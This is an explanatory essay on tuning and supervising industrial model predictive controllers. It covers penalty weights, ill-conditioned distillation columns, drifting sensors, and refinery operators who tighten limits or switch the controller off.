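On a real unit, the objective would normally be the value of the products minus the cost of feed and energy, but the coefficients need not be market prices. *A comparative study of model approximation methods applied to economic MPC* (2021) uses a simulated plant that makes ethylbenzene. The objective rewards production with a coefficient of 200 and penalizes heat use with a coefficient of 0.0005, values chosen to give a "fair trade-off" between the two. Such coefficients are weights in the same sense as Q and R, and someone has to judge whether they are right.

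The steady-state calculation also gives a Lagrange multiplier for each limit, which is the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit were relaxed. On the Shell column, raising the top product's limit by 0.01 would let u₃ fall by another 0.0064. This rate holds only for small changes, because at a flow of about 0.514 the bottom temperature would reach its limit too.

Vargan and colleagues built a tool for the refinery that uses these multipliers to find limits that cost money, mostly ones that operators have tightened and not restored. At one hour in their data, 8 of the column's 58 limits were active. The tool ranked seven of them, with multipliers from 100 to 24 million. To check the local estimates, Vargan and colleagues restored the tightened limits one at a time and solved the problem again. The two methods differed by at most 6.8%, and the other results were nearly identical.

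### When a penalty acts like a hard limit

The same prices determine whether a soft constraint will hold. Suppose the duties of the two other streams on the Shell column both rise by 0.5. With the end points at zero, the bottom temperature reaches its limit of −0.5 while the top product's flow is still well within its limits, so the temperature limit restricts steam production. Each unit the temperature goes past the limit lets u₃ fall by another 0.65. If a unit of u₃ is worth 4.6, crossing the limit earns 3 per unit.

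Let s be the size of the crossing, and leave the column's other limits aside for now. With a quadratic penalty of weight w, the optimizer maximizes

3s − ws²

and the best crossing is s = 3/(2w). A weight of 1 leaves a violation of 1.5, and a weight of 100 leaves 0.015. No finite weight removes the violation completely. The slope of ws² is zero at the limit itself, so the first small crossing costs almost nothing while it earns 3 per unit.

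With a linear penalty of weight c, the optimizer maximizes (3 − c)s. If c is greater than 3, any crossing lowers the objective, so the best value of s is zero. The table compares several penalties, first for a gain of 3 per unit and then for a gain of 5, as would happen if steam became two-thirds more valuable.

| Penalty | Violation if crossing earns 3 | Violation if crossing earns 5 |
|---|---|---|
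| s² | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100s² | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 4s | 0 | as large as the other limits allow |
| 4s + s² | 0 | 0.5 |

Engineers call a penalty exact if it gives the same plan as a hard constraint whenever a plan can satisfy that constraint. When no plan can, the problem still has a solution, but it violates the constraint. For a single limit, a linear penalty is exact if its weight exceeds the Lagrange multiplier (here, 3) that the limit would have as a hard constraint.

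The penalty of 4s therefore enforces the limit at the first steam price but not at the second, where each unit of violation still earns 1 after the penalty, however far the temperature falls. On the Shell column, the optimizer would stop only when u₃ reached its own limit of −0.5, leaving the bottom temperature at −0.93, almost twice as far below normal as the problem allows. A quadratic penalty never holds the limit exactly, but it becomes steeper as the violation grows, so an error in the estimated gain does less damage. Adding a quadratic term to the linear one, as in the last row, gives a penalty that can hold the limit exactly and also steepens as the violation grows.

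The engineer has to estimate the largest gain that the controller's calculation could find in crossing a limit. That gain depends on the prices, the model, the other weights and the disturbances, and a change in any of them can make a previously exact penalty inexact. Setting a very large weight to be safe also has drawbacks. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a linear penalty term can be ineffective if it is too small and harmful if it is too large. Qin and Badgwell note that badly scaled weights make the problem numerically ill-conditioned, so that small errors produce large changes in the answer.

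The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* describes quadratic penalties as simple, intuitive and common in practice, despite important disadvantages. With linear penalties, a single minimization can often find the solution, but the penalty has a kink at the limit, which complicates the calculation. In MPC, engineers can remove the kink by making the slack a separate variable with its own linear inequalities. Vargan and colleagues did this in their copy of the refinery controller's problem. They had also tried quadratic penalties and found them harder to tune. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023) apply linear penalties to precomputed MPC, so that the stored control law covers even states in which the original limits conflict.

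An exact penalty keeps avoidable violations out of the plan, but the temperature can still cross the limit if the model is wrong or a new disturbance arrives.

### From one weighted sum to ranked objectives

Qin and Badgwell list the purposes of an industrial MPC in order of importance. The controller should prevent limit violations, bring the controlled variables to their best values, use any remaining freedom to do the same for the manipulated variables, avoid excessive moves, and keep control of as much of the plant as possible when equipment fails. A weighted sum has no such order, because a large enough gain on one term can outweigh a loss on any other.

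The Shell column illustrates the difficulty when both outside duties fall by 0.5. Without control, the top end point would drop by 1.32, the side end point by 1.68 and the bottom temperature by 1.20. The controller has to restore the end points while bringing the temperature as close as possible to its steam-making target of −0.5. The top product's flow reaches its limit before the controller can do both. The next table shows where the column settles under three sets of weights and under a strict ranking, calculated from the benchmark's published numbers.

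| Weights on the squared errors (top, side, temperature) | Top end point | Side end point | Bottom temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.155 | −0.192 | −0.189 |
| 20, 10, 1 | −0.012 | −0.030 | −0.017 |
| 625, 625, 1 | −0.0004 | −0.0005 | 0.007 |
| end points ranked first | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |

With equal weights, the controller gives up product quality for steam. The weights in the second row come from *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, where they served a different purpose, and here they leave both end points outside the permitted 0.005. The third row uses the ratio that Purba and colleagues chose, and its result agrees closely with their simulation, in which the temperature settled at 0.0068. For this disturbance, a weight of about 62 on both end points would have been enough to keep them within that limit. A larger disturbance would need a larger weight, so an engineer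 who wants to put the end points first has to guess how severe the conflict can get.

Engineers can avoid this guess by ranking the objectives strictly. The controller first minimizes the end-point errors alone, subject to the hard constraints. It then holds that result fixed with an equality constraint and brings the temperature as close to −0.5 as it can.

Prett and Carlos García complained in 1988 that combining several objectives into one "does not allow the designer to reflect the true performance requirements". Quadratic soft constraints have a similar fault. When limits conflict, these constraints spread the violation over all the limits according to their weights, although a plant may tolerate a breach of one limit and not of another. Qin and Badgwell argue that it makes more sense to give up the low-priority limits and keep the important ones.

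The set of variables also changes while a controller is running. The controller loses a manipulated variable when a valve opens fully, an instrument fails or an operator takes over an input. At other times it may have more manipulated variables than it needs. Weights that suit one combination may not suit the next, but a ranking still specifies what to give up first.

Engineers at Setpoint and its French counterpart Adersa answered these complaints with two nearly identical products, IDCOM-M and HIECON. Both first solve a problem that minimizes the output errors. If any freedom remains, they solve a second problem that moves the inputs towards their economic targets. HIECON adds equality constraints to this second problem to preserve the output paths found in the first. Engineers can also rank the hard constraints, so the controller drops the least important ones when it cannot satisfy them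 all.

In a 1988 simulation, Pierre Grosdidier and colleagues at Setpoint showed how a controller uses priorities when an instrument fails. Their controller, IDCOM-M, controlled the composition and temperature of the flue gas and the temperature of the catalyst bed in the regenerator of a catalytic cracker. When the oxygen analyser failed, it could control only the two temperatures. These respond to the inputs in almost the same way, so holding them at independent targets requires very large input changes. A supervisory check detected this problem, and the controller kept controlling the flue gas temperature, which had the higher preset priority, and stopped controlling the catalyst bed temperature. With the check turned off, the same failure made the controller change the inputs erratically.

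*Modular Multivariable Control Applied to the Shell Heavy Oil Fractionator* proposes a similar scheme, in which users assign priorities to the process variables and the controller keeps the high-priority ones at their targets first. If the controller has more inputs than it needs, it then returns inputs to their nominal values, also in order of priority.

Industry adopted ranking only in part. Of the linear products in Qin and Badgwell's survey, only HIECON optimizes outputs and inputs in sequence when it plans its moves. DMC-plus ranks the controlled variables in its steady-state calculation, then uses a weighted sum to plan the path. Under a strict ranking, a controller will use any amount of extra steam for the smallest improvement in an end point. The last two rows of the table show that the Shell column needs little extra steam, but the amount could be larger on another process. DMC-plus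 therefore lets engineers give several variables the same priority, so that they share the error.

### Tuning in practice

Some settings follow from the process. Purba and colleagues assumed that the Shell column takes up to 300 minutes to settle and chose a 4-minute control interval, which gave a prediction horizon of 75 steps. They report that engineers found the other settings by trial and error until researchers proposed tuning rules, and that the first rules covered single-loop controllers and unconstrained multivariable ones.

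Engineers may have to search a wide range of values to find a good weight. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015), Michael Forbes of Honeywell and co-authors from Saudi Aramco and the University of British Columbia simulated a controller with one input and one output and changed only the weight on moves. They had to multiply the weight by ten each time to get a clearly different response, and their five examples run from 0.1 to 1,000. An engineer who ruled out the two most aggressive responses would still have to choose a weight somewhere between 10 and 1,000. Forbes and colleagues say that even an expert can struggle to find a good combination when there are several move weights and other settings to choose.

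The heater from the first section helps explain these large steps. With a one-step horizon and no limit on fuel, its first move towards a target of 10 is 4 ÷ (0.16 + λ), where λ is the move weight and 0.16 is the square of the heater's response to a unit of fuel. With λ at 0.016 the move is 22.7, close to the 25 it would be with no penalty. At 0.16 it is 12.5, at 1.6 it is 2.3 and at 16 it is 0.25. The weight has little effect until it is comparable with the squared response, which differs from process to process and changes with the units of measurement, so an engineer can't simply copy a good weight from one plant to another.

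Vendors have tried to replace the weights with settings that are easier to judge. IDCOM-M has two basic settings for each output, a response time and the future point at which the prediction should meet the desired path. Honeywell's funnel ratio also relates to time. According to Forbes and colleagues, many vendors supply default values or automatic tuning, which saves experts time and makes occasional users more confident about changing a controller. Honeywell's product was the only one in Qin and Badgwell's survey that automatically allowed for model mismatch. The user enters an estimate of how wrong the model might be, and the software chooses the settings that perform best in the worst case. Such automatic tuning can set how quickly the column should respond, but a person still has to decide how much quality to give up to save a given amount of steam.

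With the other products, engineers use simulation to test how the controller handles mismatch before connecting it to the plant. They change the target of each controlled variable, apply disturbances, and push the simulated process past its major limits to see how the controller responds. Then they alter the simulated process so that it no longer matches the controller's model and repeat the tests. After installing the controller, they compare its predictions with the plant's behavior before letting it control anything. They then switch it on and continue to adjust the weights as it runs.

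Qin and Badgwell point out that engineers cannot simulate every combination of active limits. The refinery column that Vargan and colleagues studied has 29 variables, each with an upper and a lower limit. Each variable can be at either limit or between them, so in theory there are 3²⁹ combinations, or about 69 trillion. Most will never occur, but nobody can list in advance the ones that will.

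## How model error defeats the optimizer in a distillation column

The weights and limits define a controller's goal, but the controller relies on its model to calculate which moves will reach it. An error of 10 or 20% in the model often does little harm, because the controller corrects its predictions at every step. In a distillation column that makes two very pure products, an error of that size can move a product's purity in the wrong direction, and the corrections can then make the problem worse.

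### A small difference between large effects

Take a column with two inputs and two measured product compositions, y₁ and y₂. Both inputs affect both products almost equally. If u₁ and u₂ are the changes in the inputs, the model predicts that once the column has settled,

change in y₁ = u₁ + u₂

change in y₂ = u₁ + 1.1u₂

Engineers call the four coefficients (1, 1, 1 and 1.1) gains. To raise both compositions by 1, the optimizer raises the first input by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Raising only y₂ by 1 takes much larger changes, u₁ = −10 and u₂ = +10, because the two inputs have to cancel in the first equation, and then only the extra 0.1 in the second equation can raise y₂.

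Now suppose the true value of the last gain is 0.9, which is 18% lower than the model's value. The same moves change y₂ by −10 + 9, so it falls by 1 instead of rising by 1.

At the next step, y₂ is 2 below its target. The controller adds the discrepancy to its predictions and calculates further changes of −20 and +20, which lower y₂ by another 2. If the column settles between moves, the error doubles with each move until an input reaches a limit. The table shows the results for other values of the last gain, with the model's value fixed at 1.1.

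| True last gain | Change in y₂ after the first move | Effect of each later correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 3 | doubles the error and reverses its sign |
| 1.10 | 1 | none needed |
| 1.05 | 0.5 | halves the error |
| 1.00 | 0 | none, although the inputs keep moving |
| 0.90 | −1 | doubles the error |

The corrections work only if the true gain lies between 1.0 and 1.2, so the engineers have to know it to within about 9%. Smaller errors can do as much damage if they occur in all four gains. If each gain is off by 5%, in the worst combination, the move of −10 and +10 would raise y₁ by 1 and slightly lower y₂, roughly the opposite of the planned effect. The plan depends on the difference between nearly equal gains, and a plant test measures that difference much less accurately than it measures the gains themselves.

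A process is ill-conditioned if it responds much more strongly to some combinations of input changes than to others of the same size, where size is the square root of the summed squares. The usual measure is the condition number, which is the largest possible response divided by the smallest. In this example, an input change of size one changes the outputs by about 2.05 if both inputs move the same way, but by only 0.049 if they move in opposite directions. Engineers call these two values singular values, and their ratio gives a condition number of 42.

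This number changes with the units of measurement. O'Connor, Siang and Elnawawi (2022), in *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning*, give a two-by-two example from a column that separates butane from heavier liquids. Its condition number is 11.7 in the original units and 2.7 after they rescale the variables by the size of typical moves. They therefore prefer the relative gain, which does not depend on units:

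relative gain = 1 ÷ (1 − g₁₂g₂₁ ÷ g₁₁g₂₂)

Here g₁₂ is the effect of the second input on the first output, and so on. The relative gain is 11 in the example above. If the last gain fell by the reciprocal of this number, one eleventh, the controller could no longer move the two outputs separately. O'Connor and his co-authors suggest 12 as a reasonable upper threshold for industrial controllers. The example would pass, so the threshold relies on engineers knowing the gains fairly well.

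### Reflux, boilup and a 20% flow error

*Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) shows where the difficulty comes from in a real type of column. The feed is half light component and half heavy. The top product should be 99% light and the bottom product 1% light. The controller sets the reflux, the condensed liquid that returns to the top of the column, and the boilup, the vapour that rises from the base.

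Raising the reflux alone sends less product out of the top and more out of the bottom. Both compositions then change a great deal, and in the same direction, because the flow of top product has to match the amount of light component in the feed. Raising the reflux and boilup together leaves the product flows unchanged and only increases the circulation inside the column, which makes both products very slightly purer. The column's condition number is 141.7.

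With the published gains, raising the top composition by one small unit without changing the bottom one requires increasing the reflux by 39.9 units and the boilup by 39.4. The difference of 0.5 determines the product flows, to which the column is most sensitive. If the reflux changes by 20% more than the controller requested and the boilup by 20% less, the difference becomes 16.4. Without further correction, the top composition would eventually change by 14.8 units instead of 1, and the bottom composition by 17.3 instead of 0.

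In Skogestad's simulation, feedback limited the error, but both compositions still reached about 6 before settling at 1 and 0. The model of the column was perfect, and the only errors were in the flows the valves delivered. He considered errors of 20% reasonable for process control because flow measurements are imperfect. The simulated controller inverted the model instead of solving an optimization problem, but an MPC with no active limits and no move suppression also tends to invert its model.

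The same errors do little harm if the controller sets the flow of top product directly and lets the reflux follow. The condition number is still 70.8, but the published gains imply that the compositions would change by 0.98 and 0.22, close to the intended 1 and 0, because an error in the boilup no longer affects the product flows. A high condition number alone therefore does not make a process hard to control. The difficulty also depends on which quantities the errors affect, and engineers partly determine that when they choose the base-layer loops, before anyone writes an objective.

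Simpler controllers avoid the large errors but are slow. In the simulation, the flow errors hardly affected two separate PI loops (PID without the derivative part). The loops corrected a disturbance in the strong direction with a time constant of 0.21 minutes, but took 30 minutes in the weak direction. *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* (Skogestad and Morari, 1988) found the same compromise in a more realistic model. Errors in the inputs ruled out a decoupler, a calculation that cancels each input's effect on the other product, while simple loops tolerated the errors but corrected disturbances slowly. Some other linear controllers performed acceptably despite the mismatch, so a designer who allows for such errors can still control this kind of column.

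### Losing an instrument

A well-conditioned control problem can also become ill-conditioned while the controller is running. In the cracker simulation by Grosdidier and colleagues, losing the oxygen analyser left the controller with two temperatures that respond almost alike, so its inputs moved erratically when the supervisory check was off.

Qin and Badgwell conclude from this case that a well-conditioned plant may contain many poorly conditioned parts. Engineers can hardly check every part that might remain after failures, so Qin and Badgwell recommend that the controller check the condition number each time it runs.

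In *Improved Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control*, Harb, Sanborn and colleagues tested this on the gains of an industrial cracker with 8 manipulated and 13 controlled variables. They call an input problematic if less than 5% of its effect is independent of the effects of more influential inputs. With all 13 controlled variables present, no input was problematic. When they removed one controlled variable at a time, as a failed sensor might, 4 of the 13 cases produced a problematic input.

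In one case, two oil flows, light and heavy cycle oil, were drawn from the column after the cracker. Only the light oil flow affects the light oil's boiling range. Without a measurement of that range, the two flows have almost the same pattern of effects, differing mainly by a factor of about 1.2. The optimizer could then exploit the remaining differences, which may just be errors in the plant test.

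Harb and colleagues assumed that the plant would keep the MPC running with up to six controlled variables missing. That allows 4,095 combinations of missing variables, and their method has to examine each of them before the controller goes into service.

### Giving up the weak direction

Commercial controllers use two main methods to prevent these large moves. Honeywell's product breaks the model into strong and weak directions and discards any direction whose singular value falls below a threshold. DMC-plus uses move suppression. The next table applies both methods to the first example, where the controller should raise y₂ by 1 and leave y₁ unchanged.

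| Method | Changes in inputs | Predicted changes in y₁ and y₂ | Actual changes if the last gain is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −10, +10 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| weak direction discarded | +0.24, +0.26 | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.50, 0.47 |
| move suppression with a weight of 0.1 | 0, +0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.48, 0.43 |

In the last two rows, both outputs move about halfway between the two targets. The controller misses both targets, but the result hardly depends on the uncertain gain. Qin and Badgwell argue that discarding a direction may do no harm if its effect is smaller than the uncertainty in the model. The result does depend on the output weights, because the controller in effect controls a weighted average of the two outputs. If one output has a much larger weight, it dominates the average.

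The two methods differ over time. A controller that has discarded the weak direction settles with both outputs near the halfway point. Move suppression penalizes each move but not the total, so the controller keeps moving at each step to reduce the remaining error. If the model is right, the controller closes about 2% of the remaining gap per step and eventually reaches both targets. If the last gain is really 0.9, the error in the weak direction grows by about 2% per step rather than doubling each step. The controller still moves the wrong way, but operators have more time to notice.

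Engineers have to choose the weights on moves by testing the combinations of variables they expect. Qin and Badgwell knew of no way to choose weights that would guarantee an acceptable condition number in every combination. Thresholds are no easier to set. O'Connor and colleagues warn that a pair of gains may be inaccurate enough to fall outside the threshold, so the software leaves a false direction in place. A higher threshold might remove a small effect that the plant needs.

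### Repairing the gains by hand

Fitted models usually contain some directions of control that are very weak or do not physically exist, according to O'Connor and colleagues. Two inputs may affect a pair of outputs in exactly the same proportion, but noise in the plant test makes the fitted proportions differ slightly, and the optimizer uses this difference to calculate its targets. Planners that search a learned model can exploit its errors in a similar way.

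Engineers often deal with this by editing the gains before the controller runs. If they know from the physics that two inputs cannot control two outputs separately, they make the gain ratios exactly equal, which removes the false direction. If separate control is possible, they move the ratios further apart. They may also delete a weak gain or accept large moves.

Each edit changes the relation between that gain and others in the model. In slides on their method, O'Connor and colleagues show a model with three inputs and three outputs in which one input-output pair has a relative gain of 61. Changing one coefficient from 6.1 to 6.6 reduces this to 11, but it also raises the relative gain of a neighbouring pair from 6.8 to 16.5. That is above the threshold, so the engineer has to repeat the process for that pair.

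The proposed solution is to round all the gains to a fixed grid in one pass. For a threshold of 12, each value on the grid is 0.9167 times the one before it, so rounding changes no gain by more than 4.35%. Each pairing of two inputs with two outputs then either has a relative gain of 12 or less or is exactly collinear, in which case the optimizer cannot try to move the two outputs independently. On a simulated column with 5 inputs and 8 outputs, the method made 10 of 13 troublesome pairings collinear and brought the other three below the threshold. It does not yet handle interactions among three or more variables, and rounding can break the mass balance, the requirement that flow into the process equal flow out plus accumulation.

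Editing gains can itself cause a failure. O'Connor and colleagues cite a case at Mitsubishi in which engineers removed a gain they considered insignificant, and the controller became unstable. In the cracker study, an earlier version of the repair method would have changed one gain from 0.51 to −0.10, reversing the predicted effect of an input. Harb and colleagues added a rule against sign changes because engineers usually know the direction of an effect even when they are unsure of its size. Their software also prompts an engineer to approve any change above 20%. The light oil repair needed a 22% change to one gain, which they assumed an engineer would accept because the original estimate came from only a few step tests.

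### Targets that jump between corners

Move suppression limits how fast the inputs change, but the steady-state optimizer may still set targets far from their current values. When the optimizer uses a linear program, ill-conditioning can make its solution jump much further from one corner of the permitted region to another. The limits on two similar outputs are nearly parallel lines on a graph of the two inputs. If one line shifts slightly, the point where they cross can move a long way, or it can leave the permitted region, making a different corner optimal.

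O'Connor and colleagues lowered the upper limit on one output from 1.1 to 1.0 in two small examples. The targets for the two inputs changed by 0.35 and 0.3 in the well-conditioned example, and by 10 and almost 5 in the ill-conditioned one. In another ill-conditioned example, lowering the limit from 1.2 to 1.0 moved the first input's target from −10 to +10.

This can happen even when no operator changes the limits. Because the controller adds its latest prediction error to later predictions, measurement noise shifts the calculated limits at every step. Model mismatch has the same effect, and the targets can bounce back and forth while the plant has hardly changed. Engineers can filter the measurements heavily or penalize changes in the targets, but Qin and Badgwell point out that both remedies slow the response to real disturbances. They also mention a method that includes the model's uncertainty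 in the target calculation, but no vendor had put it into a product at the time of their survey.

### Sensors that drift and valves that stick

Most of the evidence about faulty instruments comes from vendors and practising engineers, and none of the works discussed here is an accident investigation. These works explain how a fault misleads a controller, but not how often this has caused a spill or an injury. Accident reports could answer only part of that question, because authorities such as the US Chemical Safety Board investigate serious accidents and would be unlikely to report on a controller that spoiled a day's product.

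A sensor that fails completely is easier to handle. If the measurement is not critical, DMC-plus and Honeywell's product replace it with the model's prediction and continue without feedback for that variable, although Honeywell's product stops controlling the variable if the fault lasts too long. Both switch off immediately if a critical measurement fails.

Most products in Qin and Badgwell's survey could not detect a sensor that drifted while its readings stayed within the normal range. The controller treats the drift as a disturbance and adjusts the process to cancel it. In the first section's example, good control allowed a target of 4.5% impurity under a 5% limit. If the analyser begins to read half a percentage point too low, the controller will raise the true average to 5%. The screen will still show 4.5%, while the product exceeds the limit about half the time. Keeping the target at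 3% would have left room for this error.

On an ill-conditioned process, the drift also causes large moves. If the sensor for y₂ in the first example reads 0.1 too high, the controller raises one input by 1 and lowers the other by 1 to remove an error that does not exist.

A sticking valve causes a different problem. It stays still while the controller's signal changes, then jumps too far, and the controller has to reverse it. This creates a cycle that does not die out. The consultant Mark Darby told McMillan and Weiner in *Model Predictive Control*, a column in the magazine Control Global, that one such valve can disturb several controlled variables. If one of them is at a limit, the MPC moves several inputs in response, and the cycle spreads through the unit. Darby said that less aggressive tuning usually does not help, and neither do dead bands, within which the controller ignores an error.

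He advised plants to repair badly sticking valves before they install the controller, even if this delays the project. For milder cases, some MPC products can hold back small moves until their total is large enough to shift the valve. If the MPC drives a valve directly, it can also use the measured valve position to correct its model. During plant tests, each step has to be large enough to overcome the sticking. Otherwise the engineers record a response to a movement that did not happen, and this error becomes part of the model.

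### Models that age

A model that is accurate on the day of the test can be wrong a few years later. Catalyst loses activity, equipment and instruments wear, and the plant starts to process different feed or run at different rates. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey of MPC users in Japan in which 33% called dealing with deteriorating performance a major problem. Over the same period, the plant's record from before the controller was installed becomes a less useful baseline, so engineers find it harder to tell how much the controller still contributes.

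Many controllers also depend on a second set of models. Where a plant measures product quality only occasionally, these models use temperatures and pressures to estimate it between laboratory results. Each new result corrects the estimate, but the plant also has to refit the models from time to time.

Darby suggested watching the size of the controller's prediction corrections as a sign of the model's accuracy, but this may not reveal an error in a weak direction. In the first example, if the last gain has fallen to 0.9 and the controller raises both inputs by about 0.25, y₂ rises by 0.47 instead of 0.52. An engineer could easily mistake the difference for noise. The same wrong gain produces an error of 2 when the controller makes the large opposing moves, so engineers may discover the problem only when the optimizer first uses that direction.

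Larger controllers can be harder to repair. According to Forbes and colleagues, engineers may struggle to find which part of a large model has gone wrong, and retesting all of it takes time and disturbs production. A large controller is also more likely to make unexpected moves when it loses some of its variables. Darby added that larger controllers need more accurate ratios between gains, although they can find more profitable settings because they account for more of the plant's limits.

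Vendors have made it quicker to retest a plant. At a Saudi Aramco refinery, software moved seven inputs of a reforming unit at once, in small steps, while the controller kept the unit within its limits. The test took about four days, much less time than the original test. The software can also fit the new models and load them into the running controller. Forbes and colleagues still want an engineer to examine important changes to the models first and find out what in the process caused them. They see little need for fast automatic updates in most chemical plants, which change slowly.

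By 2015, nearly every commercial package also estimated how uncertain its fitted models were, but Forbes and colleagues reported that the controllers did not explicitly use these estimates. An engineer with an uncertain model could only make the controller less aggressive or discard the model. In the first example, the software might estimate the last gain at between 0.9 and 1.3. The controller would still plan with 1.1 and request changes of −10 and +10, unless someone had already limited its moves or removed the weak direction.

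## How refinery operators supervise, restrict and switch off the controller

The operator in the control room is usually the first to notice when a controller with a wrong gain makes large opposing changes in two inputs. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, write that operators are ultimately responsible for running a process safely and can turn the controller off at any moment if they find its moves suspect. Operators turn off controllers that have bad models, but they also turn off controllers that are working correctly.

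### What an operator can change

Howard Boder, a consultant who has installed and repaired model predictive controllers for decades, writes in *Switching off* that operators at most plants can change the upper and lower limits on manipulated and controlled variables. They can drop a non-critical variable, so that the controller stops moving a particular flow or stops trying to control a particular temperature. They can also turn the whole controller off, in which case the PID loops underneath keep running and the operator sets their targets by hand.

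*Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, reproduces a display that shows the temperature of a catalytic cracker's regenerator bed at 579.3, between a lower limit of 400 and an upper limit of 600. Engineers can set hard limits, and operators set their own limits inside them. The optimizer's target is usually a point where limits meet, so an operator can move the target by changing a limit, without changing the optimizer's prices or weights.

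Companies put the MPC above the PID loops partly so that operators can run the unit without it. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* attributes this to a culture in which process plants trust operators with a great deal of autonomy. If the MPC moved every valve directly, an operator who turned it off would have to control each valve individually.

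### Automatic shutdown and separate safety systems

A controller can also drop some variables or switch itself off without operator action. When limits conflict, it typically drops the lowest-ranked controlled variables until it finds a solution, and products such as DMC-plus switch off if a critical measurement fails. The regenerator display has one field that marks a variable as critical and another that shows the number of bad readings allowed, in this case five. After a shutdown, the PID loops and the operator control the unit.

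Separate equipment protects against fires and explosions. A safety instrumented function has its own sensor, logic and valve, and it acts when a measurement passes a dangerous value, for example by cutting off the fuel to a furnace. IEC 61511, the international standard for these functions in the process industries, requires designers to keep them independent enough of the ordinary control system that a fault there cannot stop them from working. A hard constraint in an MPC is not such a function, because it only restricts the controller's plans and depends on the same sensors and model as the rest of the calculation.

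A shutdown system gives much less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the controller. Suppose control faults would overheat a furnace once every ten years, and the shutdown system fails to act on 1% of those occasions. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the furnace overheats once in a thousand years. Now suppose a third of the control faults come from a temperature sensor that reads too low, and the shutdown system uses the same sensor. It will miss all of those faults, and the furnace will overheat about once every thirty years.

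*OperAItor* (2026), a test environment for AI supervisors, simulates an acetone plant with a similar but smaller arrangement. Eight feedback loops control the process, 22 alarms warn of abnormal conditions, and 11 independent safety functions can intervene.

Operators can override a safety system even when it is separate from the controller. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and no instrument showed the level of coolant in the reactor. According to the MIT notes, the automation worked correctly, but the operators believed that the valve was closed and the water level was too high, and they overrode an emergency pump.

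### A cracker with no room to optimize

Operators can gradually disable an optimizer without noticing. A refinery once called in Boder to look at a catalytic cracker where one large optimizer sat above separate controllers for the reactor, the regenerator and several distillation columns. The optimizer had been switched off for quite a while. Boder found that operators had, over time, tightened most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of those on product quality and equipment. Nearly all the controllers were at a limit, so the optimizer had no room to improve anything. Engineers call this clamping, and Boder considers it the most common problem he has seen with these controllers.

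In the Shell column from the section on weights, an operator can restrict the optimizer with very little clamping. The optimizer makes more steam by lowering the heat duty u₃, and it then has to raise the top product's flow u₁ to keep both end points at zero. The table shows where the column would settle after an operator changes a single limit.

| Limit in force | Top product's flow u₁ | Heat duty u₃ |
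|---|---|---|
| original limits | 0.50 | −0.318 |
| upper limit on u₁ cut from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.064 |
| upper limit on u₁ cut from 0.5 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower limit on bottom temperature raised from −0.5 to 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.065 |

In the second row, four fifths of the extra steam is lost. In the third row, the controller is still running and both products are on target, but it makes no extra steam. In the last row, the optimizer cuts the top product's flow, which it previously raised, and makes less steam than in normal operation. Elnawawi and colleagues demonstrate the same kind of reversal in a small example and warn that on a real unit it can appear as a cut in feed rate or higher steam use. An operator who sees such a move has good reason to suspect the optimizer, but the cause is a limit that a colleague may have changed days earlier.

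Operators often have a sound reason for tightening a limit, such as a faulty instrument. But conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten to restore the limit. Finding a forgotten limit is slow. The cracker controller at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia has 44 manipulated and disturbance variables and 64 controlled variables. An engineer who wants to see the measurement, target and both limits for each one has more than 400 trends to examine.

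The controller's table of gains can also mislead the engineer. For the Shell column, it shows that lowering u₃ by one unit lowers the bottom temperature by 7.20 if the other two inputs stay fixed. But while the controller holds both end points at zero, it moves those inputs too, and the temperature falls by only 1.53. Engineers recalculate the gains for the limits that are active at the time, an operation called partial pivoting. According to Elnawawi and colleagues, many companies do this in their own spreadsheets. After the recalculation, some gains change sign and others fall to zero, so an input no longer affects a variable as an operator would expect. Vargan and colleagues' ranking of tightened limits addresses the same problem.

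Boder describes two approaches to preventing clamping. Most plants let operators change the limits and drop any variable that is not critical, so good operators can judge which limits the controller should push against. A few plants lock many of the limits, so operators can change only the essential ones or turn the controller on and off. Operators then can't clamp the controller gradually, and if they turn it off, the engineers have to deal with the underlying problem. But an operator with a bad instrument may have to turn off the whole controller when narrowing a limit would have been enough. Boder thinks the better choice depends on the site and its operators.

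### A correct move that looks wrong

Some of the controller's moves look wrong even when its model and limits are all correct. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine that dries the sheet with steam in several sections. The controller adjusts the steam pressure in sections 4 and 5 to control the sheet's moisture at the size press, where the machine coats the sheet with starch, and at the reel at the end. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target.

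With two separate feedback loops, section 4 brings the moisture at the size press back to its target, but section 5 reaches its maximum steam pressure and the moisture at the reel stays off target. With MPC, section 5 reaches the same maximum pressure, but the controller then lets the moisture at the size press fall below its target to bring the moisture at the reel closer to its target.

Simple numbers show why. Suppose the sheet is still 1 percentage point too wet at the reel when section 5 reaches its limit. Suppose also that enough extra steam in section 4 to lower the moisture at the size press by x points lowers it at the reel by 0.5x. With equal weights, the controller minimizes

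x² + (1 − 0.5x)²

which gives x = 0.4. The size press ends up 0.4 points too dry and the reel 0.8 points too wet, so the sum of the squared errors falls from 1 to 0.8. An operator used to separate loops would see a moisture that was on target drop below it, and might conclude that the controller had overreacted.

An operator cannot easily tell this case from a controller with a wrong model, which would also push a good measurement off target. The usual remedies give the operator more information but leave the decision with them. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing the controller's predicted path for the process, highlighting the limits that keep a variable off target, and discussing examples like the dryer in training. They warn that without such measures, an operator may turn the controller off at every puzzling move and perhaps leave it off for the rest of the shift. An operator may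 also do the opposite, leaving everything to the controller and blaming it for whatever goes wrong.

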